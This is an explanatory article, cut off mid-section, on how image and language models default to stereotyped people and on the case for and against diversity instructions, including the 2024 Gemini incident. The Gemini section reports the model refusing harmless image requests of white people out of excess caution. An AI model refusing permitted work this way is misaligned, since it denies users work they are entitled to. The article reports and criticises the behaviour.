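# Instructing AI models to depict a range of people instead of stereotypes

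## What AI models show when a prompt does not say who

Many requests to AI models don't specify the sex, race, age or other traits of the people to be depicted, and models tend to fill in these details the same way every time. To make the people in pictures and stories more varied, developers of image generators and chatbots have, since 2022, added words to requests or to the model's standing instructions. Some users add such words themselves.

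A typical prompt, "a photo of a scientist", specifies only the person's occupation. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave this prompt and four rewordings of it to four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Between 82% and 99% of the scientists looked male, depending on the version. Women hold 48% of the jobs in the nearest US occupational category.

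Language models show similar patterns when they invent people. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 language models and found that the same few names recurred, including Elara and Elias. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

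### Terms

A prompt like the one about the scientist is *underspecified*, meaning it doesn't say who the people in the output are. Text prompts can be just as underspecified. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on how to justify demographic targets, includes a template that requests a short story and specifies only the protagonist's job and the setting. A model's *default output* is what it produces for an underspecified prompt when nobody has added anything.

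In commercial products, the model often receives instructions that the user did not write. The operator, the company that runs the product, usually gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Many image services also use *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model expands or changes the user's request before the image model receives it. A *diversity instruction* is any wording added during this process that asks for a range of people.

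Hidden steps of this kind make it hard to audit a model from outside, because a tester cannot tell the model's own defaults from the effect of an instruction. When Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a data scientist, they got only women. They had also noticed OpenAI changing their prompts, and suggest this as a possible explanation.

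The traits that people want to vary mostly come from discrimination law. A *protected class* is a group that shares a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. US federal employment law covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has read "sex" in that law to include sexual orientation and gender identity. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine "protected characteristics": age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Legislators wrote these lists mainly for employers, landlords and service providers, and image researchers use only part of them. Most of the audits below measure perceived gender, and a few add age, race or skin tone. None of the image audits measures religion or disability,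 which software cannot easily guess from a face.

### A missing group and a group with only one form

Default output can leave a group out, or include it but show every member in the same way. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, found both problems in one set of pictures. In spring 2024 they prompted DALL-E 3 for four pictures of each of a set of occupations, chosen to range from those where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women to those where fewer than 10% are. Of the 311 usable pictures, 39 showed a woman. Of these women, 26 were smiling, compared with 75 of the 272 men. The men more often looked focused on their work.

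An instruction to show women in half the pictures would address the count of 39 but not the smiles, and asking for varied expressions and postures would do the reverse. Correcting a missing group requires *range across groups*, for example women and men among the engineers. Correcting a uniform portrayal requires *range within a group*, where members of one group appear as different individuals.

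Counting the men and women in generated images can miss differences in how they are shown. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked several image models for workers of a stated gender. The models produced the requested gender, but they showed the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera. Fair Diffusion, an earlier method for correcting the gender mix, still left the woman posing or idle in every pair the paper shows.

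Headcounts can also mislead when an auditor combines too many kinds of scene, because a model could produce equal numbers of women and men overall and still show them doing different things. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and places, and kept about 2.3 million images from five models. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and human contact, and men mostly in scenes of technical or physical work.

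Writers on fairness count both problems as *representational harm*, which comes from how a group is portrayed or left out rather than from being denied a job, a loan or a service. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, analyzed 500,000 texts from five 2023 language models and scored omission separately from stereotyping. They added a third category, subordination, for stories in which members of a group repeatedly have the weaker role. How models portray a group that the prompt names is a larger subject with separate evidence.

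### Why defaults are narrower than the training data

Skewed training data explains part of this. If most captioned photographs of engineers show men, a model trained on them will mostly produce men. But models' output is often more skewed than their training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a system that produced about 10% women for "engineer" when women made up 25% of the engineers in its training set. Some of that gap may arise because captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected ("a female engineer"), so the images captioned only "engineer" may include a smaller share of women than the training set as a whole.

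For image models, a second cause is a setting called guidance. A diffusion model, the commonest kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Guidance strengthens the pull of the prompt at each step. In idealized form, the chance of producing a given image is

p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

up to a constant, where the second term is how well the prompt fits the image and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the model reproduces what it learned. Higher values give sharper pictures that match the prompt more closely, which is why products use them, but they also favor the most typical match. Suppose that without a prompt the model shows men and women equally, and that pictures of men fit the word "engineer" one and a half times as well. At w = 1, 60% of the engineers are men. At w = 4 the ratio becomes 1.5 to the fourth power, about 5 to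 1, and 84% are men. The data have not changed at all.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance scale of FLUX.2, a recent image model, between 1 and 5 (the default is 4). The share of women in its pictures changed by 15.9 percentage points, averaged over 33 occupations. Stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of tests on occupations where most US workers are men, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of tests on occupations where most are women. The researchers attribute this to guidance pushing the picture away from what the model would produce for an empty prompt. Those unprompted pictures lean female, so the push tends toward men. The size of the imbalance depends heavily on the model, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the same figures were 75.0% and 70.8%.

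Language models lose variety at a different point, during post-training. At this stage, developers tune a model that has already learned from a large body of text to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favor text that feels familiar. Even a slight preference is enough to narrow the model's answers, because the usual training objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the model will choose the favored one over the other 73% of the time when β is 10, and 99% of the time when β is 50.

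In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took the trained side in nearly all their answers to neutral questions, even on topics absent from the training. The researchers call this "default collapse". With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Instructions may therefore fail to undo a narrow default, although this one-sided training was harsher than what commercial models go through.

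Post-training also affects how models pick among answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to write down the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. To find the cause, they compared three model families before and after instruction tuning, using total variation distance, which is 0 when the answers match the requested shares and 1 when they do not overlap. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness in the output, would not fix the 70/30 split, because some requests need a value of around 17 and the service allows at most 2.

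None of these three studies of language models counted women or men in stories, so applying their results to the people in a story requires an inference, though a small one. The closest direct evidence is about names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

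### Two audits from 2026

The scientist figures come from a larger test. Gupta and Brown chose 20 occupations, ten historically held mostly by men and ten mostly by women, and wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each. They generated 20 images per prompt with each of four Stable Diffusion versions, 8,000 in all, and ran them through DeepFace, a program that labels faces as male or female. It labeled 76.4% of the images male. The US workforce shares they list for the 20 jobs average almost exactly half women, so the choice of occupations does not explain this result. Even in the ten historically female occupations, 57.6% of the images were labeled male. In the US figures, 92% of hair stylists are women, compared with 31% in the output of SDXL, the third of the four versions.

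The paper's title refers to the trend across versions, which got worse before it got better. The male share was 77.0% in SD 1.5, 77.3% in SD 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in SD 3 Medium. But the share of faces labeled white was slightly higher in the newest version (62.0%) than in the oldest (56.7%). The labels are rough. DeepFace was trained on real photographs and has only two gender categories, and its labels were checked by one author, who agreed with 48 of 50. An error rate around that level cannot produce a 26-point gap, but it matters for occupations near an even split.

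A more serious limit is that SD 3 Medium dates from 2024, but the problem evidently persists in newer models. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on scenes such as a fire or a car accident. When the prompt gave no demographic details, 85.67% of the people in danger were male and 7.86% were old. Emergencies exaggerate the skew, since the gender split was about 15 points away from even in matched calm scenes, compared with 27 in the emergencies.

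The second audit concerns text, and its result looks quite different. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the opening of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, and asked them to continue it in up to three sentences. They collected 23,800 stories, varying the animal (seven kinds), the destination (four) and the temperature. They used the animal's pronouns to measure its gender.

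| Model | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Human respondents | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Most of the animals had no gender, but 95% of those that did were male. Here too, the newer model was no more balanced. GPT-5.1 produced far more male animals than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company.

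The human row comes from about 1,300 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who completed only the version of the story set at a river, so it should be compared with the models' river stories alone. In those, the models' shares were 65.6% neutral, 31.6% male and 2.8% female. The models wrote fewer male animals than people did, and about a fifth as many female ones. Neutral wording seems to have replaced a larger proportion of the female animals than of the male ones.

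In the university's announcement, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, August 2026), senior author Melanie Walsh hypothesizes that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous contexts. Walsh adds that outsiders can examine the models only in a limited way because most are proprietary. The exception is OLMo 3, which is open source and the most neutral of the six, so it would be the natural place to look for evidence for this still untested explanation. The announcement's headline goes slightly beyond the experiment, which never asked for a children's story. But the results show that a model can stop favoring men in most of its stories and still leave women out almost completely.

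Attempts to change such defaults go back to the summer of 2022, when OpenAI began to diversify the people in DALL-E 2's pictures. In October 2023 OpenAI released DALL-E 3, which used a language model to rewrite users' prompts. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people after the model had shown German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. In October 2025 Zhang and colleagues published a prompt that gets more varied text by asking for several answers with their probabilities. In April 2026 *Who Defines Fairness?* examined prompts that aim for a chosen share of each group. In November 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues published a method for correcting what the people in a picture are doing.

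## The case for asking for a range of people, and the case against

A developer who adds a diversity instruction changes the user's request and needs to justify doing so. The oldest justification in this literature is representational harm. In a 2017 talk called *The Problem with Bias*, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach contrasted it with allocative harm, such as the denial of a loan or a job interview. The new category gave researchers a name for the problem with a model that draws only male engineers, which a fairness test designed for lending or hiring would not flag because the pictures don't deny anyone anything.

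Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, cite that talk and define representational harm as unfair depiction that affects what people believe about a group, and so how its members fare in society. By this definition, a picture's harm depends on its effect on viewers. Another view is that the depiction itself is harmful. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, draw on the argument from television research that leaving a group out can imply that its members are "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless". People can object to that message even if nobody comes to believe it. For them, a count of who appears is enough evidence, but showing harm through viewers' beliefs also requires experiments.

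*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for judging variety in language model output, divides representational harm into erasure and stereotyping. An instruction that only asks for more groups addresses erasure, but it may make stereotyping more frequent because more members of each group then appear as stereotypes.

### One default, repeated

When an illustrator draws a scientist as a man, the choice affects one picture, but a model can repeat it for everyone who asks, even though no single picture is wrong on its own. Someone who receives one picture of a male scientist can't tell whether the model shows men 52% of the time, which would match the US workforce, or 99% of the time, as one version of Stable Diffusion did. The pattern appears only across many outputs, which the company running the model is better placed to see than any user.

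Changing to a different model may not help much. Dhingra cites evidence that language models repeat themselves and that models from different developers converge on similar answers. The experimental paper *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* points out that generated images also end up in advertisements, videos and presentations, where they may influence people who have never typed a prompt.

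The argument about scale also applies to a vendor's diversity instruction, which is used as many times as the default it replaces, so one company's idea of a proper mix would still reach everyone. Scale makes the choice of default important but doesn't determine what the default should be. Dhingra argues that the value of variety depends on the task, because users want it when they brainstorm, but it is an error in answers to factual questions.

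### Whether pictures change what viewers believe

The earliest of the main experiments, by Kay and colleagues, predates image generators. They studied Google image search and found that it slightly underrepresented women: an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% in its results. They then showed manipulated search results to US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. This shifted the workers' estimates of how many women and men held each job by about 7% on average.

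According to Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias*, a news report on the study, that figure means that the pictures determined about 7% of a participant's later opinion, not that opinions shifted by seven percentage points. On that reading, someone who believed that 30% of the people in a job were women before seeing results with 70% women would now estimate about 33%. Participants' beliefs were already fairly accurate before they saw the pictures, accounting for 72% of the variation in the real gender ratios.

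Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared pictures with text. They recruited a nationally representative US sample, and 423 people finished the task. One group searched Google Images for occupations, another searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated 22 occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's gender associations, whether male or female, were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated −0.32 and the image group rated −0.62.

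The result is only weak evidence about what varied pictures would do. The experiment did not compare them with stereotyped pictures, and a picture of a person usually can't leave gender out the way a written description can.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, which *Scientific Reports* published in 2025, did make that comparison. In four experiments, US residents looked at six AI-generated faces, answered questions about each, and then estimated a percentage:

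- **Race:** how many US chefs, dietitians or journalists are white, after seeing six white faces or one face from each of six racial groups.
- **Gender:** how many accountants, math scientists or tailors are men, after seeing six men or three men and three women.
- **Beards:** how many Middle Eastern men have one, after seeing six bearded men or men with varying facial hair.
- **Head covers:** how many Middle Eastern women wear one, after seeing six who did or three who did and three who didn't.

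For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures. Compared with them, people who saw the varied faces gave less stereotyped answers to all four questions. People who saw the stereotyped faces gave more stereotyped answers to every question except the one about race, where the difference was not significant. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist. The paper gives the direction of these shifts in its text but their size only in a chart. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation.

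A less stereotyped answer isn't always more accurate. Only one in six of the varied journalists was white, far below the actual share in American journalism, so a viewer who took the set at face value would get a new false impression of who works in the field.

Sim and colleagues found weaker results when they measured how readily people link brilliance with men, a less direct measure than estimates of who does a job. Across three studies, 1,881 people tried what they believed was a new image generator. They chose occupations from a menu and saw four pictures of each, and the researchers controlled how many showed women. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures the link by timing how quickly people pair words. A higher score means a stronger link.

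| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four match it | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women, two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four reverse it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score, perhaps because the bias was already strong. In Study 1, reversed pictures lowered it by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects. In Study 2, they lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations compared with no pictures, but did not lower it significantly compared with pictures of objects. In Study 3, they had no effect. Balanced pictures, which are closer to what a diversity instruction usually aims for, had no effect in either study that included them. The pictures in Study 1 also did not change participants' stated beliefs about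 gender and brilliance.

There is little evidence that these effects last. Guilbeault and colleagues gave an implicit association test right after the searches and again three days later, when only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. But they call their implicit results suggestive, partly because scores on the test were less stable across their studies than people's stated ratings. They did not repeat the stated ratings, their more robust measure, after three days. Labroots quoted Munson, a co-author of the 2015 study, as saying that search results shift perceptions "at least in the short term". Sim and colleagues retested some participants after about ten weeks, but they do not claim a lasting effect.

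Pictures can therefore change people's estimates of a group for at least a few minutes. It is reasonable to worry that years of exposure would have a larger effect, but none of these experiments could test that.

*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the AI images offered to them were stereotyped. Making people aware of the problem did not by itself stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

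### Four objections

Many people think a model should show the world as it is, and they see an engineered mix as a false statement about society, even when the motive is kind. When Sim and colleagues asked participants in Study 3 to choose a policy for image generators, 44% wanted the real shares of women and men in each job, 32% wanted equal numbers, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted pictures that reverse the stereotype, and 1% wanted exaggerated gaps.

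The defaults are not accurate either. Women are 20.3% of US software developers, but Sim and colleagues found that only 2% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of software developers looked female. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 65% of the model's pictures of "a person" were male, though a sample of the faces in its training data had equal numbers of men and women. A vendor who wanted real-world shares would therefore have to intervene to get them. The accuracy objection does count against equal numbers in jobs where the real numbers are unequal, and it is strongest when the request concerns a real event or period, as with Gemini's soldiers of 1943. When the person is invented, such as a generic software developer, accuracy can be judged only across many pictures.

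Another objection is that users should choose who is depicted. If someone types "a doctor" and a company quietly adds "Black" or "female", it attributes to that person a request they didn't make. The usual reply is that the user didn't ask for a man either, and if nobody adds anything, the training data and the guidance setting determine who appears. That reply justifies filling in a detail the user left open, but not overriding one the user gave or hiding the addition. Simply following users' preferences will also probably preserve the skew toward stereotypes, since Kay and colleagues found that people rated search results more highly when they matched the stereotype of an occupation.

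To produce a racial mix, somebody has to draw up a list of races and assign one to each imaginary person. Critics who believe that institutions should ignore race consider this wrong whatever the result. The method that AlDahoul and colleagues built, for example, has twelve versions of the model, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and picks one at random for every picture. The categories are also unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that theirs don't cover the full range of races and genders, and their classifier agreed with the race labels on only 78% of real photographs.

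Defenders can answer that no real person gains or loses a place when a model draws an imaginary one, and that models already assign roles by race. In the same study, Stable Diffusion XL drew 88% of security guards as Black, 62% of doctors as white, and no "terrorist" as white. Removing the instruction leaves those associations in place. This answer works for invented people, but it doesn't excuse a model that grants a request about one race and refuses the same request about another, because the model is then treating the people who ask differently.

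The last objection, from people who may share the goal, is that varied pictures are cosmetic, that they change nobody's pay or chances of being hired, and that they let a company look fair at little cost. The null results on stated beliefs support this objection, as do the pictures in which the woman poses while the man works, since counting the men and women would not reveal the stereotype. However, Dhingra describes representational harm as a possible precursor of allocative harm, and there is some evidence for the link. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who had seen more stereotyped search results for an occupation favored men more in hiring decisions. No experiment described here tested whether a diversity instruction affected who got a real job, so the claim that such instructions improve anyone's prospects remains unproven.

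### The US government's position

The federal government has adopted several of these objections as purchasing policy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its first example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images.

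Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers when users ask for facts or analysis. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

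The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11. OMB tells agencies to request from every vendor of a language model an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more if they think they need it, including system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. They should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

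The order offers disclosure of system prompts as one way for vendors to comply, and OMB let each agency decide whether to ask for it. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning", interprets the order as requiring disclosure. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, faults OMB's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

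Whether these rules cover demographic defaults depends on how one reads the order and OMB's guidance together. A hidden instruction to vary race or sex, in a language model sold to an agency, looks like the "manipulation" that the order condemns. The same instruction would probably be acceptable if users could readily see it. An unadjusted default that shows almost only men seems to fall outside the neutrality rule, because no developer intended it. OMB's guidance does not mention demographic representation, and its version of the neutrality principle omits the order's phrase "such as DEI".

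The order's rules cover only models that produce language, even though its leading example is about pictures. OMB asks agencies to use the guidance for image tools "where practicable". If a service uses a language model to rewrite image prompts, the rules might cover it because of that step, though neither document addresses this.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, lists the guidance as in force from that date until December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director extends it. The order itself has no end date.

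### A hidden default or a tool for users

A vendor can vary the people in its images without telling anyone, or it can leave the default alone and give users a control. The arguments from scale favor changing the default. A user who wants one picture of a scientist has no reason to open a diversity setting, and people who later see that picture in an advertisement can't change it. Kay and colleagues saw a similar limit in stock photography. Getty Images and the Lean In foundation had created a collection with better pictures of working women, but many people looking for a picture use a major search engine instead.

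The case for correcting exaggerated gaps also supports a default instruction, since most users don't know the real share of women in a job or the share in the model's output. So does the view that leaving a group out is harmful in itself, because if women appear only when somebody asks for them, the model still presents them as exceptions.

None of these arguments requires secrecy. AlDahoul and colleagues found that varied faces had the same effect whether or not viewers knew that AI had made them. They did not test what happens when viewers know that the faces were deliberately varied, so disclosure might weaken the effect, but there is no evidence yet that it does. Secrecy also prevents users from correcting a mistaken addition, and it forces auditors to guess at the cause of odd results, as when DALL-E 3 produced only female data scientists.

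Other arguments support only an optional tool. The benefit to viewers' beliefs is too small and too short-lived to justify overriding what a user wants. People also disagree about the right mix, and no policy in the survey by Sim and colleagues won a majority. Respondents' answers also depended on what they had just seen. Women who had seen only pictures of objects mostly preferred real-world shares, while women who had seen balanced or reversed pictures mostly preferred equal numbers. Men preferred real-world shares in every group. AlDahoul and colleagues designed their system so that users could set the shares themselves, but tested it only with equal shares.

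A visible default that users can change would address most objections about choice and would probably qualify for the executive order's exception. People who object to any sorting by race would still object, and the vendor would still decide which requests trigger the default.

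## Which requests call for a range of people, and which do not

A diversity instruction that applies to every request will eventually change traits that the user or the historical record has already settled. The result is *overcorrection*, in which the people depicted contradict the request, the facts or the mix that the developer intended. To avoid it, a system has to identify which requests leave a trait open. Google's Gemini chatbot is the best-known example of a system that failed to do this.

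### Gemini in February 2024

Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Later that month, users were sharing its pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, an NPR story from that month, Gemini also often blocked requests for images of white people, and conservative commentators and others accused Google of anti-white bias. Google then turned off pictures of people. On February 23, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

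Raghavan named two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. The tuning explains the images of Black Founding Fathers, and the excess caution probably explains the blocked requests. These faults need separate repairs, because a version of Gemini that recognized every historical setting could still refuse to draw a white family, which would seem just as biased to the person who asked.

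Raghavan did not say what the tuning involved. Google may have trained the model further, added hidden words to users' prompts, or both. Other developers can learn what went wrong from the post, but not where in the system it happened.

The following week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised a relaunch within weeks. But Google didn't begin to restore pictures of people until about six months later, at the end of August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. Axios reported in March 2024 that Meta's image generator made similar historical errors.

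### Sorting a request, one trait at a time

Raghavan also said that someone who asks Gemini for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, he said, and people in a particular historical or cultural setting should look as they did or do there. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on the image generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, addresses requests that leave details unstated. OpenAI wants the model to fill in those details from the context, with "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of only the most common group.

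Put together, these statements suggest four checks, in this order:

1. If the user names the trait, follow the user.
2. If history or place fixes the trait, follow the facts.
3. If the context makes some mixes likelier than others, draw from a likely mix.
4. If nothing in the request bears on the trait, show a range.

The system should run the checks separately for each trait, because few requests settle everything about a person.

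| Request | Race or ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Named: white | Open | Any working age |
| English archers at Agincourt, 1415 | Fixed: English and Welsh | Fixed: men | Mostly young adults |
| A street in Tokyo today | Mostly Japanese | Women and men | All ages |
| A person walking a dog | Open | Open | Open |

**The user names the trait.** A request for a white veterinarian leaves sex open, so four pictures might show two women and two men, all of them white. Systems don't always manage this. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that penalizes text-to-image models for both too little variety and too much. They count changing a trait that the prompt specified as over-diversification. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues point out in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* that correcting a model's bias on ethnicity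 or age can also make its gender balance better or worse. A developer who varies the veterinarian's sex should therefore check that the veterinarian is still white.

Users also name traits indirectly. "She" indicates sex, and "a grandmother" indicates sex and rules out most ages. An earlier picture can establish a character's whole appearance. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that collects complaints about unwanted changes, describes a DALL-E user in July 2022 who was drawing a storyboard and found that the characters' ethnicity changed from one image to the next. The first picture of a character might reasonably show anyone, but after that the character's appearance is part of the request.

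If a user asks for an image that contradicts history, such as a Black George Washington for a theater poster, OpenAI says the model should do as the user asks, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". Raghavan's post did not address such a conflict. OpenAI's rule suits fiction, satire and stage casting, and it leaves the decision to the person who knows what the picture is for. The objection is that the picture may later reach people who never saw the prompt. If it were labeled as AI-generated, they would know where it came from, but not that it is historically inaccurate.

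**History or place fixes the trait.** The sex of the soldiers in "a medieval army" is nearly settled, because medieval armies consisted almost entirely of men. Joan of Arc was an exception, but making a third of the soldiers women would be historically inaccurate. Their race depends on where the army came from, which the prompt doesn't specify. In everyday English "medieval" usually refers to Europe, though Mali, Egypt and China also had armies between 500 and 1500. If the user adds "at Agincourt", the army is European.

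If a user asks for a medieval army without naming a place, the model could draw a European army and mention in its reply that it assumed Europe. If the user wanted several pictures, it could make one army French and another Malian. It shouldn't assign each soldier within an army a random race. Some medieval armies, such as the Mongols', were ethnically mixed, but choosing races at random would not reproduce their mix.

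**The setting makes some mixes more likely than others.** Most people on a Tokyo street today are Japanese, but residents and tourists from elsewhere walk there too, so a passer-by of another background would be uncommon but realistic, unlike at Agincourt. If one passer-by in twenty looks foreign and each picture shows twenty people, a picture would include one such person on average, but 36% of pictures would include none (0.95 to the power of 20). An all-Japanese crowd is therefore not an error in a single picture, and a rule that requires a foreign-looking person in every picture would overcorrect. A rule that gave seven racial groups equal shares would do much worse, leaving about three East Asian people in a crowd of twenty.

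Sex and age should be considered separately. The crowd should include women and men, old and young, because a real street does. The date also matters. In 1700 Tokyo was called Edo and Japan admitted almost no foreigners, so a street scene from that year should show only the kinds of people who would have been there, as with Agincourt.

**The request leaves open who the people are.** A request for someone walking a dog doesn't suggest who that person is. Neither do most of the occupational prompts in the audits described earlier, although some would place "a doctor" under the third check and treat the real shares of the profession as the likely mix. The choice of target, whether real shares, equal shares or something else, arises only after a request has reached this point.

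Even an open request can produce odd pictures if the system puts the whole range of people into one image. Popular AI describes a developer who, in January 2024, asked DALL-E 3 for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt reportedly made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. That fits the request, but if five groups were equally common in a town and five children were picked at random, all five would come from different groups only 3.8% of the time, and less often if the split were less even. A system that draws such a group every time doesn't reflect any population. Varying the people from one picture to the next would give the same range overall and more realistic groups of friends.

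### When the model is unsure

A model often lacks the information to determine which check applies. It may be unclear whether any women served at a particular siege, or whether "a village wedding" means a village near the user. OpenAI eventually aims to fit open requests more closely to the user's location. That would probably give most people the wedding they had in mind, but it would give the wrong setting to a novelist in Ohio whose story takes place in Kerala.

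If the model varies a trait that the historical record settles, that one picture is false, and the user may notice at once. If it fails to vary an open trait, the picture is unobjectionable by itself, and the harm comes from repetition. For a named event or a real person, the model should therefore look up who was there. If it can't, it should keep to the groups it has good reason to expect. If a developer considers a false picture nine times as bad as a narrow one, the model should vary a trait only when it is more than 90% sure that the trait is open. For an invented person in an ordinary setting, it can nearly always be that sure.

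The model can also state its assumption, as with the medieval army, and let the user correct it. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) cites research by Shaw and colleagues suggesting that users are more receptive to diversity when it is done openly and fits the context. Asking a clarifying question takes more of the user's time than stating an assumption, so it makes sense mainly when a mistake would be expensive, as with a set of illustrations for a textbook. Refusing to draw anyone is the worst response when the model is unsure, because it gives the user nothing and can look like hostility to the group in question, as happened with Gemini.

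### What a blanket instruction does to historical scenes

People learned of Gemini's failure from pictures that users chose to share, so those pictures can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the rate for two other models of that period, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

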